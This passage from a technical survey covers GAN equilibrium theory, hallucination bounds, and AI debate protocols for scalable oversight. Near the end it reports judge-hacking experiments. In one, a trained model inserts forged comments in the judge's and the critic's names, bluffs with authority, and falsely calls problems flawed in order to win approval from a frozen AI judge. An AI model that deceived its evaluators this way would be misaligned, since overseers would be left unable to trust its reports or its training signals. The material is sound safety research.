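The proof that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution depends on strong assumptions. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that training directly updates the generator's distribution in small improvements. Actual training adjusts the weights of a network of limited size, and they acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover this.

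In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), Arora, Ge and colleagues examined what happens when the discriminator and the dataset are finite. They first showed that an unrestricted discriminator would be no use with a finite dataset. If a list of examples is drawn from a smooth bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the list and the distribution is log 2, the maximum, because an unrestricted discriminator can recognise exactly the points on the list. A generator that copied the training examples would therefore score perfectly in training while remaining as far as possible, by this measure, from the distribution they came from.

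A discriminator of limited size avoids this problem because it can't memorise every point. With enough examples, it separates the training data from the generated samples about as well as it would separate the full distributions. However, it overlooks real differences. If it has n weights, and a gap of ε or less in its average scores is too small to count, then a random sample of about n/ε² examples is enough to imitate the whole distribution, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This is because networks of this size are limited in variety, so one sufficiently large sample gives nearly the right average score under all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

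Arora and colleagues constructed an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. A mixture of roughly n/ε² generators, again ignoring logarithmic factors, plays against a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything. The mixture fits into a single network with one extra layer and about n²/ε² weights. No discriminator of the given size can do much better than guess, even though the mixture may be far from the data. So an output of 1/2 everywhere, which marks success in the ideal game, does not mean that the generator has learned the distribution. They added that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, samples could look realistic to people even when the generator has not learned the distribution.

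Training won't necessarily find an approximate equilibrium of this kind, even though one exists. Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for the problem in trained GANs in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, using a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, a source with N equally likely outputs will probably produce a repeat within a sample of about √N.

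The test works as follows:

1. A program draws a batch of images from the generator.
2. It picks out the 20 most similar pairs by an automatic measure.
3. A person looks for duplicates among those pairs.

Batches of about 400 faces generated by a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the GAN could produce at most about 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the 200,000 or more images in the dataset. The duplicates could instead mean that the generator produced some faces much more often than others, which would also be a failure to match the data. The repeated faces were not copies of training images.

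Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator. The estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off, roughly as the theory predicts. They described this as a crude first test.

A generator that matches the data only approximately could leave out a rare truth entirely. Suppose one human answer in 1,000 is correct and the rest make the same error. A generator that matched the data exactly would give the correct answer once in 1,000 answers. One that always made the common error would differ from the data on only 0.1% of answers, and even a perfect discriminator would gain almost nothing from that difference.

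A larger discriminator is not a general solution either. Under a common cryptographic assumption, *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs generators whose output is far from the target distribution but which no discriminator of practical size can tell from it. A discriminator counts as practical if its size, depth and sensitivity to changes in its input grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The assumption is that simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness.

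These generators have only a fixed number of layers, but they can fool discriminators that are much deeper. More data would not help, because the result holds for the full distribution, not just a sample. It also holds when another generator could match the target perfectly. In an experiment, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not tell the output of one such generator from uniform noise. But Chen and colleagues built these generators deliberately and did not show that GAN training would produce one.

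### Some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium

A GAN can reach the equilibrium described so far only if its generator can match the data. *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) studies generators that cannot. Such generators are common because developers often restrict the generator to keep training stable.

In their example, the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ above 1. The generator receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 and can shift it by a limited amount but not stretch it, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. They proved that the original GAN game has no Nash equilibrium in this case if the discriminator is unrestricted.

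The one-dimensional case with σ = 2 shows why. The generator's closest available match is a bell curve with the same centre as the data. Against this generator, D* is about 0.33 at the centre and 0.94 at a distance of 3, where real samples are far more common than generated ones. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator gains by shifting all its samples to one side. The best discriminator against the shifted generator scores samples on the other side higher, so the generator gains by moving again.

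A GAN game can have an equilibrium even when the generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that two other versions of the game have one when the data are less spread out than the generator's samples have to be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, illustrates how gradient training may circle around an equilibrium instead of converging to it.

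Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained GANs. They trained three standard designs on each of two image datasets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator should not have been able to improve its objective. In all six cases the objective improved quickly, while the images became much worse. The generator's objective and the quality of its samples can diverge as soon as the discriminator stops adapting, which is the risk that advocates of a learning judge have in mind.

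The generators had produced good images before the freeze, so a GAN can work well without being at a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar argued that a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the generator as leader, describes the game better. One exists under mild conditions. They also defined a proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can change only slightly in response to the generator, and proved that one exists for a common variant, the Wasserstein GAN.

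Whatever the type of equilibrium, the generator's target is the data. A generator that moves first still minimises its divergence from the data, as far as its restrictions allow. In the prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues, by contrast, the protocol was reliable only if the verifier moved first, and the verifier's loss depended on the correct answer.

### Training only on verified truths

If the dataset in the 80/20 example contained only verified truths, the generator in the ideal game would learn to output only the truth. D* would be 0 on the error and, against a 50/50 generator, would start at about 0.667 on the truth, so training would shift the generator's output towards the truth until the error disappeared.

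Outside the ideal game, a model trained on error-free data can still produce false statements. Kalai and colleagues analysed models that learn a probability distribution over statements from data containing no errors. A model makes no mistakes if it only repeats its training examples or if it matches the full distribution exactly, but exact matching would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that generalises from fewer examples has to treat some unseen statements as likely, and some of these will be false.

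They made this precise by using the model as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists of equal shares of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. Then:

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

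δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the data give to the accepted statements. Birthdays are an example where the bound matters. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and nothing about a person reveals the date to someone who has not seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training.

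The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. It found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic subjects such as arithmetic. The problem is therefore greatest for arbitrary facts, and clean data could help more with mathematics.

The inequality also holds for a GAN generator, but it constrains the generator less. Kalai and colleagues expected δ to be small because of how language models are ordinarily trained, and a GAN has a different objective. A GAN generator could keep its error rate low by giving only a few safe answers and leaving out most of the truths in its data.

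*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this choice between validity and breadth. It bases its definition of breadth on mode collapse, the GAN failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. A "language" here is a set of valid strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or misses some valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the achievable combinations of error rate and breadth depend on the collection of languages, and leaves open when accepting more errors would allow more breadth.

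Even if the data contain only verified answers, the ideal discriminator gives a new discovery the same score as a falsehood. Neither occurs in the data, so p_data is 0 for both, and so is D*. A real discriminator generalises and might accept the discovery, but only because it resembles the verified answers, and a false answer can resemble them too.

Above all, the reply assumes that someone has already verified the answers, but scalable oversight is needed where nobody can do this reliably. Even where verification is possible, a GAN makes limited use of it. A program that can check answers could instead reward the model for any correct answer, including those that no dataset contains, as in RLVR.

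## When truth is the winning strategy in debate

In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict, so training favours the truth only if true answers tend to beat false ones.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues stated this condition as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped it would follow that, at every Nash equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and to find points the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play or a similar method would find approximate equilibria and stay near them, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

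A simple model shows when debate rewards honesty. Suppose a debater with the true answer beats one with a false answer with probability p, and debaters who are both right or both wrong each win half the time. If p is 0.8, telling the truth raises a debater's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 against a liar, and from 0.2 to 0.5 against a truthful opponent. Truth is the better choice in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell it. If p is 0.4, lying is the better choice in both cases, so both debaters lie.

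The ideal GAN in the 80/20 example produced the common error 80% of the time because the error made up 80% of the data. In this model of debate, the error's popularity matters only if it affects the judge. The equilibrium error rate is 0% if p is above one half and 100% if p is below it. Debate can therefore do much better than a GAN, but also worse.

Irving and colleagues tested the claim on a small scale with handwritten digits. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The random-pixel and debate figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but only between two in the debate. On the other hand, the researchers let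 the dishonest player try all nine wrong digits and counted an image as lost if any of them succeeded.

The liar had to commit to a digit before the first move. Without this rule, the honest player's success rate dropped to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies worked because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could not refute a false claim of an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. In debate, a lie is easy to refute only if the rules let the judge see the evidence against it.

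### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues also made a theoretical argument based on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an error-free program H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

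On its own, the judge can only compute H(q) for a question q. It can then decide the problems in P, the class that polynomial-time programs can solve. Irving and colleagues compared this to supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce answers that people already know how to give.

One debater, Alice, can now supply a witness x as evidence for the answer "yes", which is correct if some x makes H(q, x) true. Questions of this form make up the class NP. For example, finding a factor of a large number can be very hard, but once Alice names one, the judge can check it with a single division. The counterpart in machine learning is reinforcement learning, where a model can find solutions that people could not have found but can recognise as good.

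If Bob can reply with a y of his own, Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The class Σ₂P contains problems of the form ∃x ∀y, which ask whether there is an x such that, for every y, a condition the judge can check holds. The question about the best vacation has this form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one, and if a better one exists, Bob names it and wins. A witness alone would not settle the question, because praise for one destination doesn't show that no other is better.

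Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula, and n turns give the class ΣₙP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

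The proof relies on the standard result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula, with a polynomial-time H at the end. Alice chooses the value after each ∃ and Bob the value after each ∀. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false, so with optimal play Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

Counting primes is an example of a PSPACE problem. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. The judge asks her how many primes lie in each half of the range instead of testing all 1,024 numbers. Her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob disputes a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. In the table, her error comes from counting 1,003, which is 17 × 59, as a prime.

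| Halving | Lower half: Alice's count (true count) | Upper half: Alice's count (true count) | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512: 97 (97) | 513–1,024: 76 (75) | Upper half |
| 2 | 513–768: 38 (38) | 769–1,024: 38 (37) | Upper half |
| 3 | 769–896: 19 (19) | 897–1,024: 19 (18) | Upper half |
| 4 | 897–960: 8 (8) | 961–1,024: 11 (10) | Upper half |
| 5 | 961–992: 5 (5) | 993–1,024: 6 (5) | Upper half |
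| 6 | 993–1,008: 2 (1) | 1,009–1,024: 4 (4) | Lower half |
| 7 | 993–1,000: 1 (1) | 1,001–1,008: 1 (0) | Upper half |
| 8 | 1,001–1,004: 1 (0) | 1,005–1,008: 0 (0) | Lower half |
| 9 | 1,001–1,002: 0 (0) | 1,003–1,004: 1 (0) | Upper half |
| 10 | 1,003: 1 (0) | 1,004: 0 (0) | Lower half |

The judge checks ten sums, finds that 1,003 is not prime, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had claimed 172 and given the true count for every range, Bob could not have won, because every count he disputed would have been correct. The work saved grows quickly with the size of the problem. For numbers of up to 100 bits, about 100 halvings replace roughly 10³⁰ tests.

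The correct count doesn't have to appear in any dataset, and the judge doesn't have to know it in advance. This is the main advantage of debate over a GAN, whose ideal generator only reproduces the answers in its data. However, the truth affects the outcome of this debate only through the sums and the final test, so a judge who believed that 1,003 was prime would declare Alice the winner.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also pointed out a difficulty with random processes. The halving method can check a long simulation if each step has only one correct result. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are individually plausible but almost impossible together. For example, no single toss is suspicious in a made-up record of 100 heads in a row.

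### Debates that end too soon

The theorem allows as many turns as the problem requires. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied debates that end sooner because the judge runs out of patience. They called a debate truth-promoting if the judge reaches a correct answer at every Nash equilibrium.

In their simplest model, the world is a list of features, like the pixels of an image, and the answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They can choose which features to reveal but cannot misreport them. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing those features. A debater's payoff is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than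 its opponent's answer is. If that estimate is 0.7 and the answers are 0.8 and 0.4, the payoffs are 0.2 and −0.2.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them in N turns without the other's help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be almost as large as possible. Suppose a plan is safe only if all five of its parts are safe. All five are, but the judge initially gives each part only a 10% chance of being safe. An honest debater can show the judge every part in five turns, but with only four it has to leave one out, while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge ends up giving the plan a 0.1 probability of being safe, so both debaters do best to answer 0.1, although the truth is 1. The error approaches 1 as the judge's initial probabilities approach zero.

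Kovařík and Carey called such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They found two other kinds of difficult question. In the first, the outcome stays open until the end. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1, the last feature can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects almost every feature to be 0 may switch confidently from one side to the other after each turn. The second kind lets a dishonest debater stall by mentioning an unlikely problem. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns showing that an equally unlikely circumstance solves it.

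Their analysis also suggests a practical test. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Little or no change is weaker evidence that the debate promotes truth, because in the five-part plan example the order makes no difference but the answer is still wrong by 0.9.

Short debates work better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Three arguments for a claim multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two arguments against it divide them by 4 and 2. All five together give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. With one turn each, the debaters use their strongest arguments and the judge reaches 2 to 1, or 67%. With two turns each, the judge reaches 4 to 1, or 80%. At equilibrium, both debaters give the probability that the judge will reach, so in this example their answer gets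 closer to 89% even before all the evidence has been presented.

Kovařík and Carey's debaters can only reveal individual facts. In Irving and colleagues' game, Alice can claim that all five parts of the plan are safe, and Bob has to name one that isn't. The judge then checks only that part, however many parts the plan has. Kovařík and Carey considered such general claims critical to the success of debate but left them to later models.

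Some questions will still take too long to resolve. Irving and colleagues suggested that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about who would win a board game and have 100 moves to settle it. Alice can claim that 100 moves are not enough and prove it by playing that many against Bob without losing.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

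A general claim saves the judge work only if the opponent can find the part that is wrong. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could do this because he knew the true count for every range. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which guarantees them such knowledge, but real AI systems have limited computing power.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that it is composite with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice, who doesn't know the factors either, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can efficiently factor numbers of this kind on an ordinary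 computer.

Bob could guess which subclaim to dispute. If each round offers ten subclaims and exactly one is false, he has a one in ten chance of picking it. Over six rounds, he would follow the error to the end in one debate out of a million. Alice would win nearly every time, and training would reward her for a false answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. The problem contradicts the central claim because refuting a lie is harder here than telling it. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments, so the problem is not limited to artificial examples.

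Letting Bob win whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because he could say the same about a correct argument that is too long to check. In both cases, the judge would see a complicated argument in which every step examined so far looks correct. A better protocol has to make honesty feasible for whichever debater is right.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turns this requirement into a definition. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must work much faster than either debater and should ideally need only a constant number of human judgements, however long the task is.

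In the simplest protocol that makes truth the winning strategy, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by doing the same computation himself and comparing the results, so his work is proportional to the length of the task. If Alice drafts a long legal contract, for example, human raters have to read only a few disputed sentences.

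A second protocol also accounts for variation in human judgement. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because of a methodological flaw. She must state how likely a human is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters decide, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her.

Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long task. The protocol therefore assumes that a change of at most δ in each judgement's probability changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, where K is a constant. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, settling one objection takes roughly 20 million judgements under the protocol's constants. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical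 version could presumably use far fewer judgements.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write down a complete argument that a human could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. The debaters could explore it recursively, expanding only the disputed part, but this brings back the obfuscated-arguments problem.

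### Paying Alice only for errors she can point to

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that Bob, the estimator, has misjudged something. The debate begins with a yes-or-no question. Alice answers it, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". They then proceed in rounds:

1. Alice states whether Bob's current probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
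2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule then determines whether the original claim would hold, giving a result of 1 or 0.
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.
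5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims that must all be true for her conclusion to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither can tell which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of zero, since each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Her average gain from an argument whose flaw she can't locate is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

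A dishonest Bob can exploit this protection by treating a true argument in the same way. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives each a 90% probability, he can still reject the conclusion entirely, and Alice can show an error of only 0.1 in any one subclaim. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only when the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a constant.

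If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug fails when ten of those 40 turn out to be flawed. If the ten are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being overturned, so errors of 0.25 are enough to change the conclusion with certainty, and ρ is 4. For the chain of ten subclaims, errors of 0.1 are enough, and ρ is 10. A long mathematical proof is an extreme case, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having software verify mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for less exact ones.

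The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob starts with a false estimate, he must eventually become inconsistent or contradict the human judgement at the end. The larger reward in that round makes up for anything an honest Alice lost earlier. With d levels of subclaims, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, if her arguments are stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim.

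If Alice is sometimes wrong, some Bob can keep her average payoff below her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while one who is right 80% of the time earns at most about 0.0031 plus the margin. This upper limit holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability can make an honest Alice lose her reward but does not help a dishonest one.

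*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses these two limits to show that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Here ε is a chosen tolerance. The prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues needs the reverse order. The version dated July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier preprint, whose main theorem used a different definition of stability.

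The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01, and the assumptions about stability and Alice's knowledge can each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, which is about 0.004% when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The bound on the size of Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small.

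The theorem also doesn't explain how to train a suitable Bob. The proof constructs his strategy by gradient descent on the difference between his probabilities and the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each step needs the correct answers, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training would find it.

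### Imperfect judges and play near the optimum

These results all assume that the judge's final decision is right, or at least that human judgement is the correct standard. Irving and colleagues were less sure about people, citing evidence of belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work above some level of judging ability, but left open whether people reach it.

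Irving and colleagues also doubted whether a good equilibrium was enough. No practical system plays optimally, so debate depends on how debaters behave near the optimum. They hoped that such debaters might sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead the judge, though they admitted this was "far from a solid argument". This doubt would remain even if training reliably brought debaters close to an equilibrium.

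Even a low error rate can weaken Alice's incentive to tell the truth in the prime-counting debate. Suppose Bob disputes the correct half 95% of the time, and a single wrong choice loses him the debate. He then catches a lying Alice in about 60% of debates with ten halvings (0.95¹⁰), but in only 13% of debates with 40. An honest Alice always wins, so the truth is still her best strategy. With 40 halvings, however, lying only lowers her chance of winning from 100% to 87%, so a small additional advantage for the false answer, such as a bias in the judge, could make lying the better strategy.

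According to Irving and colleagues, how debaters behave near equilibrium also depends on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with exposing a flaw. If the payoff depends only on winning, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. The debater might search for a subtle but valid argument, or might lie. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could give a graded score instead, so that a gamble that worsens the expected result also lowers the expected reward.

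## Training debaters against a judge that does not learn

Debate theory describes how debaters behave at or near an equilibrium. Training has to bring them there using the verdicts of a real judge, which makes mistakes. In most debate experiments the judge is frozen, so its mistakes stay the same while the debaters learn.

If a frozen judge wrongly accepts some kind of argument at the start of training, it will still accept it at the end, so the training algorithm has the whole run to find that kind of argument. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting such errors instead of by being right.

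Suppose a model can answer hard questions carefully or bluff. Its careful answers are right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 65% of them. Its bluffs are right 20% of the time, but the judge accepts 80% of them. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies the odds of a bluff by e^d, where d is the extra reward a bluff earns on average, here 0.15. A model that starts with one bluff in 1,000 answers will bluff half the time after about 46 steps. By then its average reward has risen from 0.65 to 0.725, while its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%.

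A GAN discriminator would start to score bluffs lower once they became common, and their advantage, d, would shrink. With a frozen judge, d stays at 0.15. Debate tries to remove the advantage by giving the judge more evidence, without changing its weights. If a critic explains what is wrong with the bluffs and the judge then accepts only 30% of them, d falls to −0.35 and bluffing dies out.

### Early tests with fixed and human judges

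Irving and colleagues used a fixed judge in their experiment with handwritten digits. The players did not learn either, so the experiment showed that opposing arguments can help such a judge, but not what happens when debaters learn its weaknesses over thousands of games. A player that learned could have tried the most successful lies on every image, claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

Later experiments used human judges and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to a review by Kenton and colleagues. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* then found that debate helped judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported that debates between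 language models improved verdicts when only the debaters could read the text.

Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate in such experiments weakens when the judge can read the text too. Part of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacks, rather than from helping the judge check an argument. Oversight often requires help with checking, because the judge can read the whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

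Most of this work measured how well a judge decided a debate and did not use the verdicts to train any model. A few researchers trained debaters on QuALITY, but they assigned each debater a wrong answer to argue for half the time. Training with assigned answers can teach a debater to argue better, but not to give better answers.

### What a model learns when nobody argues back

Using a stronger judge does not by itself prevent judge hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with AI judges on tasks whose answers no program can check. A separate "gold-standard" judge rated the models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring above those trained with judges that did not. This advantage depended on training the reasoning judges on the gold-standard judge's own reasoning. But with enough training, even the small model Llama-3.1-8B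 learned patterns that fooled stronger judges such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Kenton and colleagues kept the known answers out of training, so they could use them to track judge hacking as it developed. Their debaters came from a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

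In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it without hearing from a critic. The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the corresponding numbers for wrong solutions. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

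The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can reveal hacking even when accuracy barely changes. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.5. If it later accepts 79 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 81%, but its MCC falls to about 0.21.

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. The accuracy of her answers peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A developer who didn't know the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward.

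Alice's most striking method was to add comments to her solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, who did not take part in the baseline. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

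In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. She assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it in the morning, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The right answer is 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she had also written remarks in Bob's name finding no flaws and remarks in the judge's name calling the answer correct.

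A trick like this spreads quickly because it works on any subject. A sentence claiming that the judge is convinced fits algebra and geometry equally well, but a mathematical method helps with only some problems. Consistent with this explanation, rewards from an AI judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from an answer checker did, and the difference was larger when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. They concluded that learning to persuade a judge, and to hack it, generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems.

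Two changes that did not involve a critic made the results worse. In one test, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. Alice hacked this judge faster than she hacked the baseline judge. In another, Alice had to write short numbered steps that would be easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the required format took effort away from the mathematics.

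### Adding a critic that learns

When Bob criticised the solutions and learned alongside Alice, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. RLVR, which rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, reached 77.3%. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The judge's MCC also stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline.

The two-point gain at the peak is small and comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warned that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They put more weight on the accuracy staying high. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when best to stop training, so a method that peaks and then collapses is of limited use even if its peak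 is high.

The effect of the critic can be written as a formula. Let J(a, c) be the share of the judge's votes that solution a wins after critique c. J never changes, because the judge is frozen. Alice's expected reward for solution a at training step t is:

R_t(a) = average of J(a, c) over the critiques c that Bob writes at step t

As the critic Bob learns, he writes different critiques, so R_t changes even though the judge J does not. In a GAN, the discriminator itself learns, so its own score for a sample changes.

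The formula also shows that Bob, the critic, can get any verdict that the judge would give after some critique, but cannot teach the judge anything that lasts. If no critique within the rules would convince the judge that a solution is wrong, that solution keeps its high reward, however well Bob learns. In a GAN, by contrast, an update to the discriminator can lower a sample's score directly.

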